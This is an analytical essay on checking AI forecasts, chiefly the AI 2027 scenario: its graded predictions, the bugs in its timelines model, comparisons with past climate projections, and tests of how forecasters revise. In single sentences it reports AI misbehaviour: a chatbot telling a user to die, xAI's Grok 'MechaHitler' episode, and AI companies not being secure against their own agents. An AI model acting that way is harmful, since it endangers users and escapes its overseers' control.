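Progress on SWE-bench Verified was surprisingly slow. The authors had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on pace, except that probably no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The authors are very unsure about this because companies rarely disclose such figures.

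They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these were easier to get right. They admitted that one, which described how companies train models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, was already true when they published it. Another was that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. They called "MechaHitler", a 2025 episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok, a potential counterexample, but left the matter open because users had partly provoked it and the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged.

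The scenario was clearly wrong about competition. In it, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

The overall figure of 65% depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. If those seven averaged 100%, for example, the other eight would need to average only 53% to give 75% overall. The project preferred to combine the results within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%.

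The authors explain that they are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be. This is a good reason to give computing power less weight, and since the choice made their own scenario look less accurate, they can't have made it to flatter themselves. But the choice matters, because at a pace of 84%, the events of January 2027 would happen in May 2027 instead of December 2027. Ideally, the authors would have set the weights when they published the scenario, but they did at least report both results.

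### Two grades for one trend

The coding time horizon also received two grades, but for a different reason. The graph published with the scenario, which showed the horizon at 80% success, contained an error. Actual progress had a pace of 0.66 relative to the line on that graph, and 1.04 relative to a central trajectory from the scenario authors' April 2025 timelines model that matches the scenario's dates.

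Both calculations use the same measured time horizon. Suppose nine months have passed since publication. If the line on the faulty graph reaches that horizon after about six months, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or roughly 0.66. If the correct line reaches it after 9.4 months, the pace is 9.4 ÷ 9, or 1.04.

People had already used the graph to judge the scenario. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The post called this strong evidence against the model behind the graph, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. GPT-5's result was evidence against the graph, but the corrected trajectory came from the same model and was almost exactly on pace. An auditor should grade the public forecast at 0.66, because readers saw the original graph, and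 judge the method by the corrected trajectory's 1.04.

### Grades from outsiders

*Checking in on AI-2027* was more favourable than the authors' own grading. In October 2025 it concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". It counted the benchmark predictions as successes although Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, fell slightly short of them, scoring 62% on OSWorld against a predicted 65% and 82% on SWE-bench Verified against a predicted 85%.

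Readers objected that the OSWorld score came from a revised version of the benchmark. The revision raised one older model's score from 28% to 36% but lowered another's from 38% to 31%, so it isn't clear which way the change affected the comparison. Readers also questioned whether the 82% score should count, because the model had made many attempts in parallel and a scoring system had picked the best.

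The grade for SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on these choices. The *AI 2027* team counted a rise from 72% to 74.5%, which is 19% of the predicted rise to 85%. The outside assessment gives the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, a score of 80%, which would be 62% of the predicted rise. One reader pointed out that the highest score on the benchmark's official leaderboard when the scenario came out was 65.4%. From that starting point, 74.5% is 46% of the way to 85%.

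Another objection was that a delay of weeks is not small for such a short forecast. If something due after four months takes five, it has taken 25% longer than predicted, so progress is at 80% of the predicted pace. The outside assessor accepted this calculation and noted that, at the same rate, the events of January 2027 would happen around June 2027. One reader thought the pace was no more than about 67%. Reporting lateness in weeks makes a scenario look best when it has just come out, because a constant pace slower than predicted produces longer delays as time passes.

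One critic argued that even a committed sceptic would have made similar predictions for mid-2025, so getting them nearly right proved little. Nobody in the discussion knew of other forecasts for the same scores, but the AI Digest survey discussed above provides a rough baseline. Its respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, but *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of the year and so was probably further off. *AI 2027* did much better on revenue, which the respondents greatly underestimated.

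### The dispute over research speed-up

The article in Second Thoughts argued that the 65% average hid the most important part of the forecast, which was how much AI is speeding up AI research. It reported that this speed-up was only 17% of the predicted amount.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that 17% was a pace, and that it was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of AI's starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already noticeably helping researchers in early 2025. METR then published a randomized trial in which software developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimate of that help in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning.

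Suppose forecasters first thought that AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and would make it 1.4 times as fast by December. They now think the speed-up went from 1.0 to 1.2. If the grader measures progress from the original April estimate of 1.2, there has been none, so the pace is zero. Using the revised estimate of 1.0 gives an increase of 0.2, exactly as predicted, so the pace is 100%.

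The low grade is correct for the published forecast, which predicted the level AI would reach. The AI Futures Project says the grade is "arguably" too harsh, and that is true if the aim is to predict what happens next. At a pace of 17%, the events of January 2027 would not happen until 2035, which makes no sense if the speed-up is growing as quickly as forecast. A single multiplier can't express errors in both the starting point and the rate of growth, so the auditor should report them separately.

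Part of the confusion came from how people described the figures. In his reply, Lifland described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%. Second Thoughts also gave the pace for revenue as 80%, but Lifland explained that this was the average for revenue and valuation. Since valuation was at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%. The article's author added corrections after the exchange.

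All these estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the speed-up directly. The METR trial found a slowdown, while Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if the staff were right, research overall would speed up much less, because experiments also require computing power.

### The August revision

By spring 2026, AI companies' revenue had risen above the scenario's prediction and valuations had almost caught up. Lifland relied on private-market prices when he said valuations were close to the $1 trillion predicted for April. One reader preferred official figures, and OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion.

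In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace from about 65% to 70–90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the update also changed the list of predictions. It removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. It also began grading the research speed-up from public AI systems separately from the speed-up inside the leading company. Measuring how much progress had accelerated would require comparing the pace for only the predictions on both lists.

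The largest error now concerned public attention to AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They still think AI has become much more prominent, and wonder whether they chose the wrong measure. They may have, but they chose it before they knew the result, so the error should stay in the record.

The authors thought their early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They thought the mid-2026 section was less accurate, mainly because of what it said about China. They also doubted that real companies were as well protected against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees as the story described. They noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

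If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast forward by only one month in response. The grading did little to settle the disagreement between him and his two co-authors. All three had the same grades, but their median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

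### The scenario's figures for the end of 2026

The February article also listed what *AI 2027* predicts for the end of 2026, which gives auditors another set of figures to check.

| Measure | Scenario, end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | Above $65 billion by the end of July |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion, sought in September |
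| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | Probably above 1.7 times at one company, but very uncertain |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | No reliable measurement |

The revenue figure is for Anthropic and comes from a Reuters report in August that cited one unnamed source. If it is right, revenue passed the scenario's figure at least five months early. The valuation is what OpenAI was seeking from investors, according to a Bloomberg report at the end of September. If the valuation in the story grows at a steady rate from $1 trillion in April 2026 to $2.5 trillion in December, it passes $1.4 trillion around July, 15 months after publication. OpenAI was seeking that valuation after 18 months, so the pace is about 83% of the scenario's. Lifland has said that the story seems to show $3 trillion for December, which would lower the pace slightly.

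These comparisons use Anthropic for one measure and OpenAI for another, although the scenario describes a single leading company. The February comparisons used OpenAI for both. Choosing the leading company on each measure will make the scenario look more accurate, since the best of several companies is likely to come close to an ambitious prediction on some measure. It would be fairer to use one company for every measure or to report results for all of them.

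The time-horizon projection may never be graded properly, because three working weeks is about 120 hours, far beyond the range in which METR's measurements are reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam instead uses data from real work inside OpenAI, and finds that the length of task AI could complete there with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected. His data can't prove the projection wrong, because it was for METR's tasks. But benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so his data are evidence against the scenario's assumption that AI agents will do long research tasks as well as they do benchmark tasks.

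### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things continue fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI then suddenly improves so much that it takes over most office work. Good grades for the first story do not show that the second will happen. A sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* had few objections to the technical predictions for the period before 2027, but doubted that AI could then carry on research without people. Lifland thinks evidence about this will appear beforehand, but that people will have to look for it carefully.

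The most relevant evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

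METR also tried to find what caused the acceleration, which a pace multiplier can't show. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and that events are five months ahead of *AI 2027*. An overall figure of 1.7 can be ahead of the scenario's 1.9 for the end of the year because the 1.9 covers only software research, while overall progress also depends on the supply of computing power. If software accounted for half of earlier progress and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software research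 would have to be 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

In August, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance under the same team's most aggressive model. The team had just graded its scenario as running late on average, but three months later thought it was running early on the measure that matters most to the story. If the new estimate is right, the average pace across revenue, benchmarks and other measures was a poor guide to the pace of the feedback loop.

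That estimate is hard to check. METR says its range of plausible accelerations runs from 1.3 to 3, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is also much less clear without Anthropic's unreleased models. A Mother Jones article, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and it notes that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

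METR and Naam could both be right. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at messier work at OpenAI. AI could be improving quickly at well-specified tasks and slowly at messier work. The scenario's causal claim depends on AI improving at both, because a company can't hand over its research to AI that only does well-specified tasks.

Anthropic has a better criterion for accelerated AI research than the scenario does. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs. A scenario writer could attach a similar test to each important causal step. Cotra, who works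 at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In November, the company said only that it "may imminently" do so.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*AI 2027* attracted attention partly because of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described AI progress year by year. He had meant to continue the story until AGI, but stopped at 2026.

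Kokotajlo wrote the essay more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The *AI 2027* website credits it with predicting that models would work through problems in writing before answering and use more computing power to do so, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. The essay's best-known error concerns propaganda, which AI has not made as effective as Kokotajlo feared. Second Thoughts mistakenly attributed this error to *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo corrected the attribution in the comments.

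The author's own team chose which successes to list, so the list can't be used to calculate a success rate. An independent grader would have to go through the whole essay to calculate one.

Even a high success rate might be partly a selection effect, since the essay became famous after its predictions started to come true. Suppose 200 people had written such essays in 2021, and only four of them had real skill. If a skilled writer has a 20% chance of producing an essay this accurate and anyone else has a 2% chance, we should expect about 0.8 accurate essays from the skilled writers and 3.9 from the others. Only about one in six accurate essays would then come from a skilled writer. That is still much higher than the one in 50 among all the essays, so the essay's accuracy is evidence of skill, but not proof. Scott Alexander said that the *AI 2027* team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky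 as last time".

*AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's ability because it was famous before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out, so it can't have been singled out later for being right. But he wrote it with a team, so its results can't be credited to him alone. Most of its predictions also depend on the same few assumptions about how quickly AI improves.

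## Finding the cause of an error, and checking forecasts that are not yet due

Most forecasts combine a model of how something works with guesses about its inputs. A good model can give a bad forecast if the guesses are wrong. To find out which part failed, auditors can use conditional evaluation, which means rerunning the model with the actual inputs and checking whether the error disappears.

Suppose someone predicts that a company will spend $2 billion on training and that this will raise a benchmark score by 20 points. The company spends $1 billion and the score rises by 10. The score forecast was 10 points too high only because the forecaster misjudged the budget. If the score had risen by 20 on half the budget, the score forecast would have been correct even though the forecaster had underestimated the effect of each dollar by half.

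### Old climate projections

Climate science is the best precedent, because climate models need future emissions as an input, which depend on human decisions. RealClimate (2019), a climate science blog, points out that even a model with perfect physics would have got the temperature wrong if it used a carbon dioxide level of 450 parts per million for 2020, as some old models did.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examines 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970. It first compares the projected warming with measurements up to 2017, and counts a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

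They then corrected for forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. For both the projections and the measurements, they calculated how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would imply:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from 0.6 watts of extra forcing, and the real figures were 0.2°C and 0.4 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the formula gives 1.85°C in both cases, so the whole error came from the assumed emissions.

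After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. Five that had failed now passed, but one from 1970 that had passed now failed. It had got the temperature right because two errors roughly cancelled. Like several others of the time, it ignored the heat that oceans absorb, which made its warming too sensitive to forcing. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low.

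The correction itself assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing. If so, a well-known 1988 model run with three emissions scenarios should give about the same corrected result for each. Two scenarios passed this test, but the third failed because its forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, far from what happened. Conditional evaluation is therefore least reliable when the real inputs differed greatly from the assumed ones. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* presents the same comparison with temperatures up to 2020.

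Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict emissions. That excuse is weaker for AI forecasters, because anyone who publishes a date for AGI is also predicting how much companies will spend on it. The auditor should therefore grade both the date and the model behind it. The auditor should also list the inputs before starting, because otherwise a forecaster can blame any miss on one of them.

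### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Its median date was 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has this form:

affordable effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

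Algorithmic efficiency measures how far improved methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. Transformative AI becomes possible when affordable effective compute reaches the amount required.

The closest thing to a conditional evaluation is of a later model, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates the required compute in the same way as Cotra's but also lets AI speed up research. With Davidson's settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the model with updated figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His low estimates of this progress therefore account for roughly a decade of the gap between his date and current forecasts. The updated figures would also bring Cotra's date forward, but not necessarily by as much,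 because her model doesn't let AI speed up research.

This test is weaker than the climate one because correcting Davidson's model only produces another forecast, whereas Hausfather and colleagues could compare the corrected models with measured temperatures. Nobody can replace the fourth input, the compute required for transformative AI, with its real value until such AI exists. If that estimate is too low, the updated dates are too early.

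The shift is also hard to divide among the inputs. Suppose a forecaster thinks the required compute is 12 factors of ten away. They expect spending to add 0.1 of a factor of ten each year, hardware 0.1 and algorithms 0.2, so the wait is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 years. In fact, spending adds 0.4 and algorithms 0.5, while hardware adds 0.1 as expected, so the wait is 12 years. Correcting either spending or algorithms alone shortens the wait by about 13 years, to 17, but correcting both shortens it by only 18. An auditor who corrects spending first will therefore attribute about 13 years to spending and five to algorithms, while one who corrects algorithms first will reverse those figures. Averaging the results from the two orders attributes nine years to each.

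The auditor should also find out whether the forecaster could have avoided the error with the information available at the time. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the error in Davidson's model to poor estimates of key parameters, but the group has also attributed it to faster progress than expected. The error is a research mistake if the forecaster misjudged a quantity that others had already measured, and a forecasting mistake if the forecaster failed to foresee that its growth would accelerate. The auditor can tell which happened only from a dated list of the original inputs.

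The AI Futures Project says that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a "surprisingly good track record". One of its examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. The first prediction failed, and the second isn't due yet. If a method produces dates 30 years apart, one of them will probably look reasonable.

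### Testing the *AI 2027* timelines model

Before a forecast comes due, auditors can check the model behind it by running its code, changing its assumptions and applying it to the past. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal did this with the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised titotal for sharing the code behind the graphs and letting the model's authors respond to the criticisms.

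The model predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of tasks (measured by how long they take humans) that AI can complete with 80% success, until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. This version gives 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Most of the remaining weight is on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time.

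With a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon in minutes after t months is:

- exponential: 15 × 2^(t/4.5)
- superexponential: 15 × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After three years, the first formula gives 64 hours and the second about 9,900 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. The second reaches infinity after 45 months, because its shrinking doubling times (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … months) add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The model then assumes that AI speeds up research, which shortens the wait further under both formulas.

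titotal objected that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If AI could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, the formula would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and then go to infinity a month later. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the model's logic ties the speed of doubling to how capable AI already is. By that logic, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. The reply rescues the formula, but it also means that users will get nonsense if they change one setting and leave the other alone.

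The authors give two arguments that time horizons should grow superexponentially. The first is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines the horizon by how long tasks take people. The horizon can only reach infinity by a given date if its growth is at some point faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one task to another, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier.

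The first argument shows that the curve must bend upwards before such a system exists, but not that it was already bending in 2025. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though they think this less likely. They also agree with titotal that many curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures. Even so, they now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

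Lifland's own estimates don't fit the formula either. Without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he estimated how hard it is to go from tasks of one hour to four hours, one week to four weeks, and one year to four years. His answers for hours and weeks implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, but his answers for weeks and years implied 30%. The model still uses one percentage throughout because Lifland found no better formula that was comparably simple.

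#### Running the model backwards

Applying a forecasting method to earlier years, or backcasting, revealed an outright bug. The model assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. To fill in the values between, the code multiplied the speed by a constant factor at each step. Lifland had meant to do this only to the part above 1. If f is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the two formulas are:

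- in the code: 1.1^(1−f) × 8.5^f
- intended: 1 + 0.1^(1−f) × 7.5^f

Halfway there, the code gives a speed of 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1.87. The mistake is easier to see at points before the start. If we go back a quarter of the same distance, the code gives 0.66, which would mean that older and weaker AI had slowed research down by a third. The intended formula gives 1.03. Correcting the bug moved the median date later by nine months.

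The authors had not run this check before publication. They also found that the bug had made their exponential curve look more accurate than it was. The curve's doubling time was too short for the early data, but the bug made past progress look slow, and the two errors partly cancelled, as in the 1970 climate projection. After the correction, the exponential curve fitted the early data worse and the superexponential curve fitted much better. The authors call the better fit largely luck and give it little weight, because the data points are few and come from three different sets of tasks.

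#### Finding what drives the result

An auditor should also check whether a report's conclusion depends on the data it presents. The model's second version starts from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the benchmark of machine learning research. titotal noticed that the simulation didn't use the date from this curve. Instead, each forecaster had entered an adjusted date. The authors agreed that their write-up hadn't made this clear, and revised the write-up.

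They also clarified that the claim that the curve's assumed ceiling made little difference was true only for the range of ceilings they had tried. If the ceiling is below the score that the model requires, the curve will never reach that score, so a sensitivity test has to include values that a critic would choose.

Readers of *AI 2027* could test its assumption of superexponential growth by switching it off. With the other settings at their medians, changing from superexponential to exponential growth moves the arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes doing this because the curve looked suspicious, but its author had missed many of the problems titotal found. Switching off an assumption shows how much it affects the forecast, but not whether the code is correct.

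All the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the authors, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. This roughly doubled the time from publication to the median date, from 28 months to 55. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 but rejected titotal's description of the model as "bad".

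titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a model with little theoretical or empirical support. The authors answered that such decisions depend on some view of AI's future anyway. Someone who starts law school, for example, is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. How much the corrections matter depends on the decision. A plan that pays off only if coding is automated by 2027 lost almost half its chance of success, while a 30% chance is still a good reason for a government to prepare.

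### What the later model changed

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. With Lifland's median settings, the new AI Futures Project model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one with superexponential growth. The authors broke down the difference:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
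| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than predicted. The first delay came partly from recognising that software improvements get harder to find, and partly from assuming smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated. The bug explains about half of the reduction in assumed speed-ups, and a more cautious way of filling in future values explains the rest. The authors say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence did. Someone watching only benchmark results could not have anticipated most of the revision.

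The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth in the new model, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, moved the date earlier, to 2030.

Lifland also moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model and was glad he did. The adjustment is sensible, but its size is a guess, and one earlier success is little evidence for it.

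By August 2026 the group no longer relied on time horizons alone. It had added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, and each author chose how to weight the three methods. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that it is easier to say how large a coding speed-up would amount to full automation than how long a time horizon would.

Fixing an error in a model doesn't guarantee a more accurate date. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the original model will have been closer than the corrected one. That would suggest that another assumption had pushed the date too late and offset the bug. An auditor who compared only the dates would wrongly recommend the original model.

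### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some errors are visible in the forecasts themselves. The chance of an event by 2035 can't be lower than its chance by 2030, and the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one.

A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, fails a consistency check. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should come soon after the first, even if employers take decades to replace anyone. The 69-year gap shows that at least one of the answers is a poor guide to what respondents believe, but not which one, so an auditor shouldn't just pick the date that suits their own view.

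### How forecasts should change over time

Suppose an analyst gives an event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and expects to give it 30% next month. The analyst already has a reason to lower the forecast. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Over many questions, increases and decreases should therefore balance. If an increase is usually followed by another, the forecaster is reacting too slowly to news.

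An auditor can also check the size of the changes. For a consistent forecaster who starts at probability p, the squared changes up to the final 0 or 1 should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 30%, that is 0.21. A forecast that goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60%, down to 30% and finally to 0 has a total of 5 × 0.3² = 0.45. A single case like this may be chance, but a forecaster who averages 0.45 from that starting point is overreacting.

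These tests must include questions about events that have already happened. As a deadline approaches, the probability of an event normally falls while it hasn't happened, because there is less time left, and jumps to 100% if it does happen. An auditor who looks only at open questions will therefore find a downward drift even in perfect forecasts.

Median dates cause more confusion, because they move later whenever the event fails to happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The median is 6.6 years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved a year later even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

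An auditor can estimate how much of a delay in a forecast's median date comes from time passing without the event. If there is no other news, each year that passes moves the median later by a fraction of a year, equal to the event's current yearly chance divided by its yearly chance around the median date. Both chances assume that the event hasn't happened yet. If the chance is 2% a year now and 20% a year around the median, a year of waiting delays the median by only about 0.1 years, or just over a month. A longer delay means the forecaster has changed their mind.

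When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028. By December, his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The eight months that passed without such a system can explain little of that delay, since he had thought one unlikely in 2025. The change was also larger than the difference between the dates, because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone. It only has to replace a company's coding staff, while the superhuman coder has to match a company with 30 copies of every coder, all as good as its best and working 30 times as fast.

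His median then moved earlier, to mid-2028 in April 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update noted that the forecasters' dates now lay between their original ones and those of December. The dates haven't drifted steadily in one direction, but a few revisions by one small group aren't enough to establish that the group updates well. The August dates are also conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, so they aren't directly comparable with forecasts that allow for deliberate slowdowns.

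Outsiders have made mistakes when tracking these revisions. Zvi wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events after publication. But the AI Futures Project says the median was already 2028 at publication, and Lifland told AXRP it had moved later while the team was writing. In January 2026 the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which gives modal years and medians separately. To reduce confusion, the group also changed the default display on its website from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's.

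Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", a widely quoted median, needs the same care. That date moves later as months pass without the event, even if users have learned nothing else, but time alone can't move it earlier. A move to an earlier date is therefore clearer evidence of a change in opinion than a move to a later one, unless different people are now answering. It's better to choose a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and follow the probability the crowd gives to AI passing the test by then.

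Ranges should also change in a predictable way. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, the group answered that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range could easily widen in any one year. If progress looks slow, the likely dates spread over more years, partly because computing power and research staff are expected to grow more slowly in the distant future.

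## Checking forecasts about states and the balance of power

One published score can settle a forecast about a benchmark, but forecasts about states, such as which country will lead in AI or whether a trade restriction will work, are harder to settle for five main reasons.

### Why these forecasts are hard to grade

People often disagree about what to measure. Stanford University researchers said in their 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). About two weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind. A prediction that China would "catch up by 2026" could therefore count as correct by Stanford's assessment but wrong by CAISI's.

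Some of the evidence needed to check these forecasts is secret. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, believes that the Chinese company DeepSeek "likely" trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips smuggled into China despite an American ban. Outsiders don't know how many such chips China has, so their estimates of its computing power are partly guesses. States hide their plans even better. In *AI 2027*, members of China's Communist Party discuss blockading Taiwan in mid-2026. An auditor who finds no report of such a discussion should grade the claim "cannot tell", not "false".

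Many political events happen only once. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo correctly predicted in his 2021 scenario that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, but he expected this in mid-2024 and it happened in late 2022. An auditor can't rerun the decision to see how often it comes that early. The auditor can pool this forecast with others about government decisions, but there won't be many, and the decisions will have little in common.

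Other claims depend on what would have happened under a different policy. Anthropic writes that American export controls on AI chips seem to have been "incredibly successful", and the Council on Foreign Relations credits them with helping American companies gain a seven-month lead. An auditor can measure that lead, but not the one America would have had without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it can't show how the gap changed when they took effect. Some Chinese developers may also train models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. An expert in a TIME article that SemiWiki reproduces expects the gap would be bigger without it.

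Both sides of the dispute over export controls can explain almost any result. If Chinese companies make more chips, supporters can argue that they would have made even more without the controls, while opponents can argue that the controls forced them to. An auditor can ask each side to predict something observable, such as Huawei's chip output in 2027. The result would show which side made the better prediction, though it wouldn't prove what the controls caused.

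A forecast can change what governments do. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an American AI model in February 2027. If American officials and companies prevent the theft because they took this warning seriously, the forecast will have caused its own failure. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website Kritik Bakış, argues that whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress, so forecasts of imminent superintelligence could encourage a race. Auditors should ask for evidence that officials acted on a warning before excusing its failure, because otherwise every false alarm could count as a success.

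### One Chinese model, several verdicts

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top Arena's AI coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It came third on an index combining nine evaluations, behind two American models, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

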